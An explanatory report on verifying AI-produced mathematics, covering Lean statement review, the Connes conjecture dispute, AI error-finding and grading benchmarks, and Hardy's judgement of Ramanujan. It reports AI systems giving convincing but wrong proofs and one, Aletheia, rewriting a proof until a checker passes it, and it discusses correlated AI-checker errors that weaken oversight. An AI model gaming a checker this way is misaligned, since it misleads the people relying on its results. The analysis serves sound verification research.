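Checking takes longer when the author has written new definitions. OpenAI's release of 1 August 2026 is the best-measured example. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens used to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The model that found the solutions then formalized each argument.

Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements, which OpenAI put in twelve separate files, at 55.6 KB. Nobody has to read the proofs, which are 379 times as large as the statements. The statement file for the Connes conjecture has 223 lines. If the other files have lines of similar length, all twelve have about 1,700 lines in total.

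However, the statements depend on 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote for the purpose, even though every file also imports Mathlib:

| Statement file | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Binary and spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |
| The other seven files | 90 |

The amount of work therefore varies greatly. Someone checking the Ramsey result has three definitions to read. The closest vector result shows that a problem about grids of points, which matters for the design of cryptography, is hard for computers. Its file defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of problems. If either definition is wrong, the theorem may not apply to real computers.

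The software company noze also examined the release. Its *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files contain no `sorry` and declare no new axioms. The statement files do contain `sorry`, but only because they omit the proofs on purpose.

It is less clear who read the definitions. OpenAI says that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. The files' metadata labels them "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system did the recorded review. Kallel and El Louadi accept that a person may still have read the definitions.

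### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public argument about what Lean had verified. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups are completely determined by their *group von Neumann algebra*, an algebra that keeps some information about the group and loses the rest. The conjecture covers countable groups that meet two conditions:

- In an *ICC* group, every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form hgh⁻¹.
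- A group has *property (T)* if, roughly, whenever it acts on a Hilbert space and almost fixes some vector, it exactly fixes some non-zero vector. A Hilbert space is a kind of space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

An algebra can lose information about the group it is built from. For example, the two-bit numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group under addition with carrying, where 01 + 01 = 10, and a different group without carrying, where 01 + 01 = 00. Both groups have the same algebra, because the algebra of a finite group in which the order of addition doesn't matter depends only on the number of elements. These groups are too small to meet Connes's conditions, but OpenAI's model used a similar carrying trick inside much larger groups that do.

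Within a day of the announcement, a critique claimed that the new groups were not ICC. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the critic traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, found two separate failures, and formalized both objections in Lean. The abstract also states that the conjecture remains open.

Kallel and El Louadi, who take no position on the mathematics, report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and that other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the critique looked machine-generated. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

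The critique's main objection is that some lemmas in the proof apply to a different class of groups from the ones OpenAI built. If the definitions are right, this objection fails, because the kernel checks that a lemma's conditions hold whenever a proof uses it. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. The accepted proof therefore shows that groups meeting this condition exist, even if the accompanying paper describes them badly.

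The critic's own Lean code does not change this. If Lean had accepted proofs that the same group is and is not ICC, it would have accepted a contradiction. More likely, the critic formalized a different group or a different condition.

Kallel and El Louadi hold that objections of this kind take the most work to settle because, in their view, reading the statement is not enough. They seem to be wrong, since once the kernel has accepted the proof, only the statement and its definitions are left to question.

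They do raise one real question about OpenAI's definition of property (T). Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, while the usual definition covers all Hilbert spaces. The formal condition might therefore be too easy to satisfy.

For countable groups, a short argument shows that it is not. Suppose a group almost fixes a vector in some huge Hilbert space. Applying every element of the group to that vector gives only countably many vectors, and the smallest closed subspace containing them is a Hilbert space on which the group acts. Any Hilbert space built from countably many vectors has an exact copy in the lowest universe, which the formal definition covers. If the group fixes a non-zero vector in the copy, it also fixes one in the original space.

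The critique matters even less because Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a separate counterexample, found mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. The two groups in the construction have the same building blocks and differ only in how one block acts on the other. Zhou checked the argument, used Lean for selected parts, and thanks a colleague for reading the manuscript carefully. The paper also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T).

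Connes's conjecture is therefore false whether or not the critique is right about OpenAI's groups. Weisstein's entry on the reference site MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, already lists it as disproved. The abstract claiming the conjecture remains open was still circulating on 13 September.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A paper can contain errors even when a valid formal proof accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks for an AI system: finding any proof that Lean accepts for a given, correct formal statement, and faithfully translating a whole text, including each definition and step. An AI system can succeed at the first task by replacing a faulty step in the paper with a different one that works.

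The Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result reportedly does not correspond to the written one. This does not undermine the theorem that Lean checked, provided the theorem is stated correctly. But mathematicians who want to learn the method will read the written version, which still needs checking.

A paper can also claim more than its formal proof covers. OpenAI released six papers, dated 4 December 2026, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But the papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and anyone who needs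 that result will have to check the written argument.

### Does the work move to scarce experts?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that cheap formal proofs move the backlog from proofs to statements. AI systems can produce certified claims at a rate limited only by money, but someone who knows both the field and Lean has to read each statement. Few people know both, and AI companies cannot increase their number by buying more computers.

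The argument depends on how long each reading takes, and their own estimates vary. They call the 223-line Connes statement an afternoon's work for the right reader, but later write that certifying it would take a specialist days. The difference matters in the example of a field with 80 expert hours a week:

| What the expert does | Hours per claim | Claims checked per week |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole proof | 20 | 4 |
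| Spends three days on the statement | 24 | 3.3 |
| Spends an afternoon on the statement | 4 | 20 |
| Spends five minutes, as Buzzard did | 0.08 | 960 |

If ten claims arrive each week, the backlog grows only in the first two rows. If AI raises the number to 50, an afternoon per claim is also too slow. Kallel and El Louadi are therefore right about statements full of new definitions, but Buzzard's case shows that the time per claim can fall a lot.

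A specialist also has to confirm a definition, such as that of property (T), only once, and then anyone can reuse it. At least three AI-generated counterexamples to Connes's conjecture were circulating by late August, and one approved statement of the conjecture would have worked for all of them. The specialist doesn't have to be the Lean user, because the Lean user can explain the code and the specialist can judge whether it matches the field's usual meaning.

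Their main evidence is a comparison between the unit distance result, which mathematicians accepted quickly, and the Connes result, which they argued about for weeks. But OpenAI had recruited experts to digest the unit distance result, and there is no sign that it did so for the Connes result. The difference in reception may be due more to recruitment than to Lean.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can take over the reading. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. To check that a Lean statement matches a question in English, it would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to check that version against the English too. The checking can end only when somebody judges that a formal statement has the intended meaning. Kallel and El Louadi take this point from the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that no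 proof can show that a program's specification matches the physical machine it runs on.

This rules out a formal proof of statement fidelity, but it doesn't mean the judge has to be human. An AI model that reads the English and the Lean and gives an opinion does the same job as the expert, and may be right or wrong in the same way. Testing is needed to find out whether such a model is good enough.

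A similar reply applies to Bastounis and colleagues' proof that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but programmers can easily see that many programs stop. Similarly, the theorem shows that no algorithm can translate every text correctly, but it does not establish how often a good translator would fail on ordinary conjectures.

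### Making statements easier to check

The easiest improvement is to use library definitions wherever they exist. Kallel and El Louadi recommend this, and it is the main reason Buzzard needed only five minutes. Authors can also add to the shared libraries. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a version of the unit distance proof whose general theorems have moved to a library called TauCeti, leaving only the parts specific to that problem. But people have to review new library definitions, and Mathlib already has a review queue.

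When new definitions are unavoidable, authors can prove simple facts that would be false if a definition were wrong. In the example about cubes, a good test would be to prove that 23 is not a sum of eight cubes. This is true for positive cubes but false if negative cubes are allowed, so the attempt would reveal the mistake.

Statements should also be in separate files, as they were in OpenAI's August release, so that reviewers can find them and Comparator can confirm that the proof matches. Reviewing a statement before anyone has a proof is even better. Lean's public formalization leaderboard, lean-eval, works this way. People propose problems that need mostly Mathlib definitions, reviewers examine them, and Comparator checks each solution automatically. The repository described in plby's *Erdos90* contains a version of the unit distance proof prepared for lean-eval.

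Finally, Kallel and El Louadi want a named person to take responsibility for each statement. This reviewer would confirm that it matches the original question, and journals would record who had done the work and, where possible, someone would pay for it. They suggest four levels of assurance:

1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The author has also put the statement in a separate file for review.
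3. A named expert has approved the statement.
4. Someone has also published an explanation of why it matches the original question.

By their account, the August results reached the second level, while the unit distance result in effect reached the fourth. They also propose that authors publish the hours people spent reviewing each statement and a list of definitions that don't come from a reviewed library. A program can produce that list automatically, so an editor with a hundred formal proofs and one available specialist could quickly see which statements needed the most time.

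## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI systems can now find many of the errors in mathematical papers, and some mathematicians run their drafts through one before posting them. But these systems miss some errors and report others that don't exist. The reliability of a pass or a rejection depends on how often the checker makes each kind of mistake and on what share of the claims it receives are true.

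### A search for counterexamples in 793 papers

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, reported a search for false theorems in recent arXiv papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who worked on the study, describes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. The researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and graded for severity.

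| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The major errors were in about 39 of the earlier papers and two of the later ones.

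Gehrunger does not say whether a person, a program or another AI model verified the counterexamples. He writes that "the model reported major errors", so mathematicians may not have confirmed all of these errors. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a proof, but if an AI model did the checking, some of the 39 could still be false alarms.

### Why the rate fell

The fall is probably not due to chance. If the true rate had stayed at 5.9%, a sample of 137 papers would contain two or fewer major errors only about 1% of the time. But the size of the fall is uncertain, because two errors in 137 papers are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 5%.

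Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The table fits his explanation, since the share of papers with a major error fell by 75%, compared with 47% for minor errors and 22% for edge cases. An author with a list of faults would fix a false theorem before adding a condition that every reader would assume anyway.

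He also suggests that AI models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments, and there is some reason to expect this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error. In the June First Proof test, Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI proofs tended to pass quickly over the hardest step.

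But hidden errors in AI-written papers could probably explain only part of the fall. Gehrunger reports that over a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use in August and September. If AI writing hid every major error in a quarter of papers, the rate would fall from 5.9% to about 4.5%. It would have to hide the errors in three-quarters of papers to bring the rate down to 1.5%. Some authors may not disclose their use of AI, but the gap between a quarter and three-quarters is large.

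If authors are fixing their errors, recent papers are more reliable than older ones, but if AI models can no longer detect the errors, recent papers only look more reliable. Researchers could test which explanation is right by planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written papers and comparing how many a checker finds.

### Why counterexamples give a lower limit

If the verification was sound, the true share of papers with a major error is at least as high as the search found. It is probably higher, because many errors produce no counterexample.

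A theorem may be true even if its proof is wrong. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but computers have confirmed it for an enormous number of cases. A paper with a worthless proof of it would therefore go into the "none" row of the table.

Some false theorems cannot be refuted by a single counterexample. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Suppose a paper claims that an odd perfect number exists. Refuting the claim would require ruling out every odd number, so showing that 15 is not perfect would not be enough.

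A counterexample may also exist but be too hard to find, like the number 800,322,180, which refuted one of Zhi-Wei Sun's conjectures. The MathArena study covered only errors in main theorems, not in lemmas.

### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

*K2-Horizon* introduces MathErrataBench, a test that covers whole papers. It consists of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating approximate answers. The test lists 717 known faults in these preprints. The researchers found most of them through corrections authors made in later versions. Eleven AI models each read every paper once and listed the faults they found.

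GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known faults, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. A fault is serious if repairing it takes an essentially new proof or a major loss, or if it cannot be repaired at all. The next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%, though it ran at a lower reasoning setting. But GPT-6 Astra found every known fault in only 46% of the papers, so in most papers, fixing everything it listed would have left at least one known fault.

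These figures do not include false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 faults per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 of the 717 known faults. Some of the remaining reports may describe real faults that the authors never corrected, and others may be wrong. The benchmark does not penalise extra reports, so it favours a model that makes many.

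The average model found 50% of the faults in theorems and other formal results, but only 35% of the overclaims in the surrounding text. One paper, for example, claimed faster convergence for its method than its analysis proved. A formal proof would not expose this kind of overclaim.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, also measured false alarms. They used 16 AI answers on which the referees in the June First Proof test had agreed. The referees' reports identified 24 errors in 13 of the answers. When GPT-5.5 read the answers in the ordinary way, it found 54% of these errors, and about a quarter of the errors it reported were false alarms.

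The team got better results by having an AI model first rewrite each proof as a series of short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. With this method GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, with almost the same proportion of false alarms as before.

The blocks helped the checker find an error in an answer to an Olympiad problem. One step proved that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the checker caught it when the block containing the later step quoted exactly what the earlier step had proved.

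### How do AI graders compare with experts?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models grade whole proofs. 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems, and seven AI models graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. Wrong rejections were less common. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, rejecting 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed.

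DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was nevertheless close to the experts' (72.2% versus 67.7%), because its two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. For every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would reject 83 of the 677 good proofs and pass 128 of the 323 bad ones, so it would pass 722 in total but get 211 verdicts wrong.

GPT-5.2 Pro is a year old, and newer models are likely to be better graders. Stricter instructions may not improve older models, since a stricter marking scheme hardly changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts.

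Correlations can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used an AI grader to score Olympiad-style proofs by 14 models. The grader's average scores for the models had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, where 1 would be perfect. But averaging over many proofs hides grading mistakes that cancel out. The paper recommends human checking as well when the grade of an individual proof matters.

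Experts do not always agree either. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 test cases with grades from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Even so, they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 AI models agreed with the experts' grades.

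*GTBench* (2026) found that an AI grader agreed with experts on graph theory proofs about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, the grader seemed to have difficulty with subtle errors in definitions, which can make a whole proof irrelevant.

AI graders can be too strict as well. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an AI model graded students' proofs alongside teaching assistants. Where they disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's. This would be a bigger problem in research, where a new approach may be the most valuable part of a paper.

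### What a pass or a rejection is worth

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. This is much better than DeepSeek-V3 managed. The table shows what happens when it checks 1,000 claims:

| True before checking | Passed | Share of passed claims that are true | Rejected | Share of rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 true, 70 false | 80% | 15 true, 630 false | 2% |
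| 90% | 855 true, 10 false | 99% | 45 true, 90 false | 33% |
| 99.7% | 947 true, 0.3 false | 99.97% | 50 true, 2.7 false | 95% |

The 30% row resembles Aletheia's answers to open Erdős problems, 31.5% of which were correct under some reading. Rejections of such answers are nearly always right. A pass makes an answer much more likely to be correct, but one in five answers that pass is still wrong.

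The 99.7% row uses the familiar figure for Ramanujan's notebooks. Nearly every entry that passes is true, but so were nearly all the entries before the check. Most of the rejected entries are true as well, because the checker rejects 5% of the 997 true claims and only three claims are false. Discarding the rejected entries would lose about 50 true results to remove about three false ones. The checker would still save work if mathematicians reread only the 53 or so rejected entries, where they would expect to find almost all the errors.

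The same calculation works for any starting probability. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the share of true claims the checker passes, divided by the share of false claims it passes. Here the multiplier is 95% ÷ 10%, or 9.5. If 30% of claims are true, the odds start at 3 to 7, and a pass raises them to 28.5 to 7, a probability of 80%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 87.7% of good proofs and 39.6% of bad ones, so its multiplier is only about 2.2. A pass from a grader with those rates would raise a 30% chance to 49%.

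A high pass rate from AI reviewers is not alone evidence that the answers are right. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. New instances of the same models then reviewed these 125 answers and passed 84%, but no experts checked the results. Reviewers that accepted every right answer and 80% of the wrong ones would pass 84% even if only 20% of the answers were right.

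Some of the counterexamples in this study refuted only the literal wording of a conjecture. One was the trivial group, which has only one element and was probably meant to be excluded. A reviewer that reads the conjecture just as literally will accept such a counterexample.

### Why a second AI opinion may add little

If a second checker is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it should remove most of the false claims that got through. If it makes the same mistakes, it removes none. Starting again with 1,000 claims of which 30% are true:

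| How many of the 70 false claims that passed the first check also pass the second? | True claims passed twice | False claims passed twice | Share of these that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, because the mistakes are independent | 271 | 7 | 97% |
| Half | 271 | 35 | 89% |
| All, because both checkers make the same mistakes | 285 | 70 | 80% |

The eleven models tested on MathErrataBench often miss the same faults. All eleven missed 72 of the 717 faults, when fewer than one would be expected if they had missed faults independently at their individual rates. GPT-6 Astra missed 162, and the other ten models together found only 90 of those.

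Some of the overlap must arise because some faults are hard for everyone to see, but models also share errors for other reasons. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models gave the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions more often when they were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty did not explain this trend. As AI models improve, each checker could therefore become more accurate, but adding a second one could help less.

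*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims, and pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones. The study then used probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were at least as closely correlated.

A model grading proofs can miss a mistake that it would have made itself, even if it doesn't favour its own work. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for such favouritism and found that graders gave almost no advantage to proofs from their own model family.

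A wrong proof is more likely to be accepted when an AI system keeps rewriting it until a checker approves it, as Aletheia does. If each new version of a wrong proof has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65%. The system then presents the version whose error the checker missed. Barkallah and colleagues describe earlier research in which a grader missed the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. The earlier researchers dealt with this by taking out the doubtful lemmas and checking them separately in a fresh session.

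### What makes checks more independent

Running the same checker again helps least. In Barkallah and colleagues' test on the First Proof answers, repeated ordinary readings found hardly any new errors. Using a model from another developer helps more, but this approach is limited too, since every model missed the same 72 faults.

A different method can help even with the same model, as when the block-by-block check found 66% of the errors instead of 54%. But eight runs of the block method with a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors in 100 arXiv papers. A different kind of AI judge may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is not about mathematics, compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that they tended to go wrong in the same places.

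An explicit counterexample solves much of this problem because nobody has to trust the model that found it. Euler's factor of 2^32 + 1 would refute Fermat's claim no matter who or what suggested it. This is the main strength of the MathArena study's design, if something more reliable than another AI's opinion verified the counterexamples.

Researchers are also training AI models to support counterexamples with formal proofs. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) does this by removing a condition from a true theorem and asking the model for a case where the conclusion fails. In one example, the rules for a sequence make the 14th term equal to the 13th plus 103. The theorem is that the 14th term is not 523 if the 13th is not 420. Without that condition, a sequence whose 13th term is 420 is a counterexample.

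A formal proof provides the same independence for true claims, because the proof checker's kernel does not share a language model's blind spots. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the kinds of evidence for machine-made results, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by programs that test the result by running it. An AI model's opinion and human judgement are both in the lowest group.

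Human experts can still contribute something to checking that another model may not. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) chose to test AI systems on Banach spaces, a topic in analysis, partly because they could check the results themselves. They explain that a checker has to understand the definitions, the cited results and the surrounding literature.

People judge a proof less independently once they have read an AI review of it. In the Ramanujan Challenge, a contest whose entrants submitted written proofs and code, human graders received AI summaries and paid special attention to the problems the summaries flagged, according to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026). This saves time, but a grader who concentrates on the flagged steps may overlook an error elsewhere. To guard against such bias, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared how often its human judges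 agreed with the AI model before and after it began showing them AI summaries. It also withheld the summaries in experiments where an AI grader had chosen which proofs the judges would see.

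## How far should an unchecked claim be trusted, and what should be checked first?

The best guide to how far to trust an unchecked claim is how often similar claims from the same source, in the same subject, have turned out to be false. Checkers with limited time should start with the claim where an hour of work is likely to prevent the most harm, which is often not the claim most likely to be wrong.

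### How Hardy judged the letter of 1913

Ramanujan's first letter to Hardy contained about 120 results and no proofs. The Indian mathematics institute IMSc retells C. P. Snow's account, in which the letter at first bored and irritated Hardy. He and Littlewood went through the formulas that evening, starting at about nine, and decided before midnight that the writer was a genius and not a fraud.

Hardy later explained in his lectures that he began with the formulas he recognised. One was a classical result of Laplace's, and another resembled results he had proved himself. He then proved two of the integrals, which took more trouble than he expected, although he was an expert on them. Three formulas about continued fractions "defeated me completely", but he thought them too strange for anyone to have made up. Finally he considered whether the writer was honest, and decided that "great mathematicians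 are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

This last step compares two unlikely explanations. Suppose one letter-writer in 10,000 is a great mathematician and one in a million could fake formulas like Ramanujan's. A million letter-writers would then include 100 great mathematicians and one such faker, so a letter like his would be genuine about 99% of the time.

Hardy's reply of 8 February 1913 was more cautious. In the letter, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, he asked for proofs and sorted the results into three classes: already known or easy to deduce, new but mainly curious, and seemingly new and important. Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?* says the only results Hardy immediately put in the important class were the statements about counting primes. Hardy warned that almost everything in that class depended on the rigour of the proofs, and the statements about primes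 turned out to be false.

Hardy then adjusted his trust subject by subject. In a later letter, excerpted in *Make the Acquaintance of Neville*, he told Ramanujan that the result on primes was wrong, unsurprisingly, given the gaps in the proof. But he had no reason to doubt the work on continued fractions and elliptic functions. The errors other mathematicians found later mostly follow the same division.

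### The mathematicians who did not help

H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson reportedly received letters from Ramanujan before Hardy did. Berndt repeats a report that they returned the letters without comment, while Wolfram writes that neither responded. Both accounts rest on Littlewood's memory more than 60 years later, so it is uncertain whether Baker and Hobson read the formulas. Wolfram notes that they worked in fields fairly far from Ramanujan's.

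Mathematicians are usually right to ignore unsolicited letters claiming new results. Berndt sympathises with Baker and Hobson, who ignored Ramanujan's letters, because many mathematicians receive false proofs of famous conjectures from amateurs. Ignoring the letters saves time in nearly every case, but it risks missing work like Ramanujan's.

M. J. M. Hill, a professor in London, looked at some of Ramanujan's work, which an engineering professor in Madras had sent him. One claim was that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12. Hill (1912) replied that Ramanujan had fallen into the "pitfalls" of divergent series and that the three series sent to him all had infinite sums. Hill added that he had no time to read further during term.

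Hill was right about sums in the ordinary sense, but Ramanujan was using a different meaning. Under that meaning, −1/12 is sensible because it is the value of the zeta function at −1, where the series that originally defines the function does not converge. Hill had seen a few strange claims of one kind, whereas Hardy had a much more varied list and could recognise some of the results.

Ramanujan suggested a fair test in his second letter to Hardy. He asked Hardy to verify the results by standard methods and, if they agreed, to accept that the theory behind them might have some truth. Wolfram notes that the results Hardy already knew pleased Ramanujan most, because they confirmed that his method worked.

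### Which parts of Hardy's reasoning apply to AI?

Testing a source on known results still works. Anyone can give an AI system problems that mathematicians have already solved and count the correct answers. But the solutions must be unpublished, because a model may have learned published ones in training. First Proof uses unpublished solutions for this reason. For Ramanujan, even rediscoveries of published results were a reasonable test, because he had read so few books that he was unlikely to have seen those results.

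Hardy argued that Ramanujan's formulas must be true because nobody could have invented them. This argument is much weaker for AI because it assumes that convincing falsehoods are hard to produce. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that looking convincing is evidence of truth only while the two are correlated, and that generative AI breaks the correlation because its developers optimise it to produce plausible output. Tao makes a similar point in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, saying that bad mathematicians used to write badly as well, which warned readers, but that AI "has broken that signal."

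How far to trust a convincing proof depends on how often wrong proofs also look convincing. Suppose 30% of a system's proofs are right and all of those look convincing. A convincing proof then has a 98% chance of being right if 1% of the wrong proofs also look convincing, but a 46% chance if half of them do.

The argument still partly holds for exact formulas. If a surprising formula agrees with a direct calculation to 50 decimal places, that is strong evidence that the formula is correct, regardless of who or what proposed it. But most theorems are not formulas that a computer can test this way.

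Hardy also had to rule out fraud, but an AI system can produce a false proof without anyone meaning to deceive. *IMProofBench* (2025) found that the models it tested almost never declined to answer and offered convincing but incorrect proofs when stuck. Human graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of the solutions. Some newer systems do decline, as Siege did on five of the ten problems in October's First Proof test.

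The Cambridge mathematician E. H. Neville gained further evidence by meeting Ramanujan in Madras in early 1914. In *The Discovery of the Genius of Ramanujan*, Neville (1914) wrote that talking to him about his methods had turned belief in Ramanujan into certainty. Mathematicians can question an AI model too, but its explanation may be as plausible and as wrong as its proof. They cannot question the model behind OpenAI's October release, because the company has not released it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

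### How the two kinds of source differ

According to Hardy's obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Ramanujan relied more than most modern mathematicians on generalising from numerical examples, so many of his claims had passed at least some numerical tests before anyone else saw them.

AI developers also filter results, but how well they do it varies greatly. The 200 Aletheia answers that people later graded had all passed its own filter, and 68.5% of them were fundamentally flawed. OpenAI published its October results before people had finished checking them. 王 (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had advised the company not to wait until people had verified or even understood everything. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*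 (2026).

Ramanujan's methods also changed slowly. He told Hardy in April 1913 that he had been using the same method for eight years, so checking his early notes gave evidence about the reliability of later ones on the same subject. In England he learned what counts as a proof, and Hardy wrote in his obituary of Ramanujan that he then knew whether he had proved a theorem. The error rate of his later papers should therefore be estimated separately.

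AI systems change much faster. OpenAI's main entry in First Proof went through three models in eight months, from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. An error rate for one model may be badly out of date for the next, even if the company sells both under the same name.

Ramanujan's errors were mostly in analytic number theory, so later readers knew where to expect them. First Proof's batches of ten problems are too small to reveal a similar pattern for AI. Readers also cannot assume that a system capable of hard mathematics will get the easy parts right. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that AI-written mathematics can look flawless yet contain blunders such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. In First Proof's June test, by contrast, the gaps were mostly at the hardest steps. Different models may therefore make errors in different places.

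### Checking a random sample

A sample can give an error rate for a collection that is too large to check in full. Suppose someone picks 300 claims at random, checks them all and finds no errors. The error rate of the whole collection is then below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

To see why, suppose that 1% of the claims were false. Each pick would have a 99% chance of being true, and the chance that all 300 were true would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked:

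| Claims checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Work at 20 hours a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20,000 hours |

Establishing that a source is as reliable as Ramanujan's notebooks would take about 1,000 checks that found no errors. Even 300 checks would take 75 weeks in a field with 80 expert hours a week available for checking. If the source were an AI model, its developer would probably have replaced it by then.

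Smaller samples can still be useful. Roughly 216 of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof. If specialists checked 30 of these at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than 19 of the 216 were wrong. At 20 hours per result, checking the sample would take 600 hours, compared with 4,320 for all 216.

The result depends on doing three things properly:

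- **Choosing at random.** A source that picks its own examples will tend to pick good ones.
- **Settling every claim.** If a checker finds no errors but gives up on 20 of the 300 claims, as many as 6.7% of the sample could be false. The abandoned claims are probably the hardest, so they may also be the least reliable.
- **Catching the errors.** A checker who misses half of the false claims doubles the upper limit from 1% to 2%.

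If the checker finds one false claim among the 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%, so the sample is still useful.

### Sampling subject by subject

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of claims. In a collection of 3,254 claims, the same number as in Ramanujan's notebooks, ten false claims would give an overall error rate of 0.3%. If all ten were in one group of 100, that group's error rate would be 10%.

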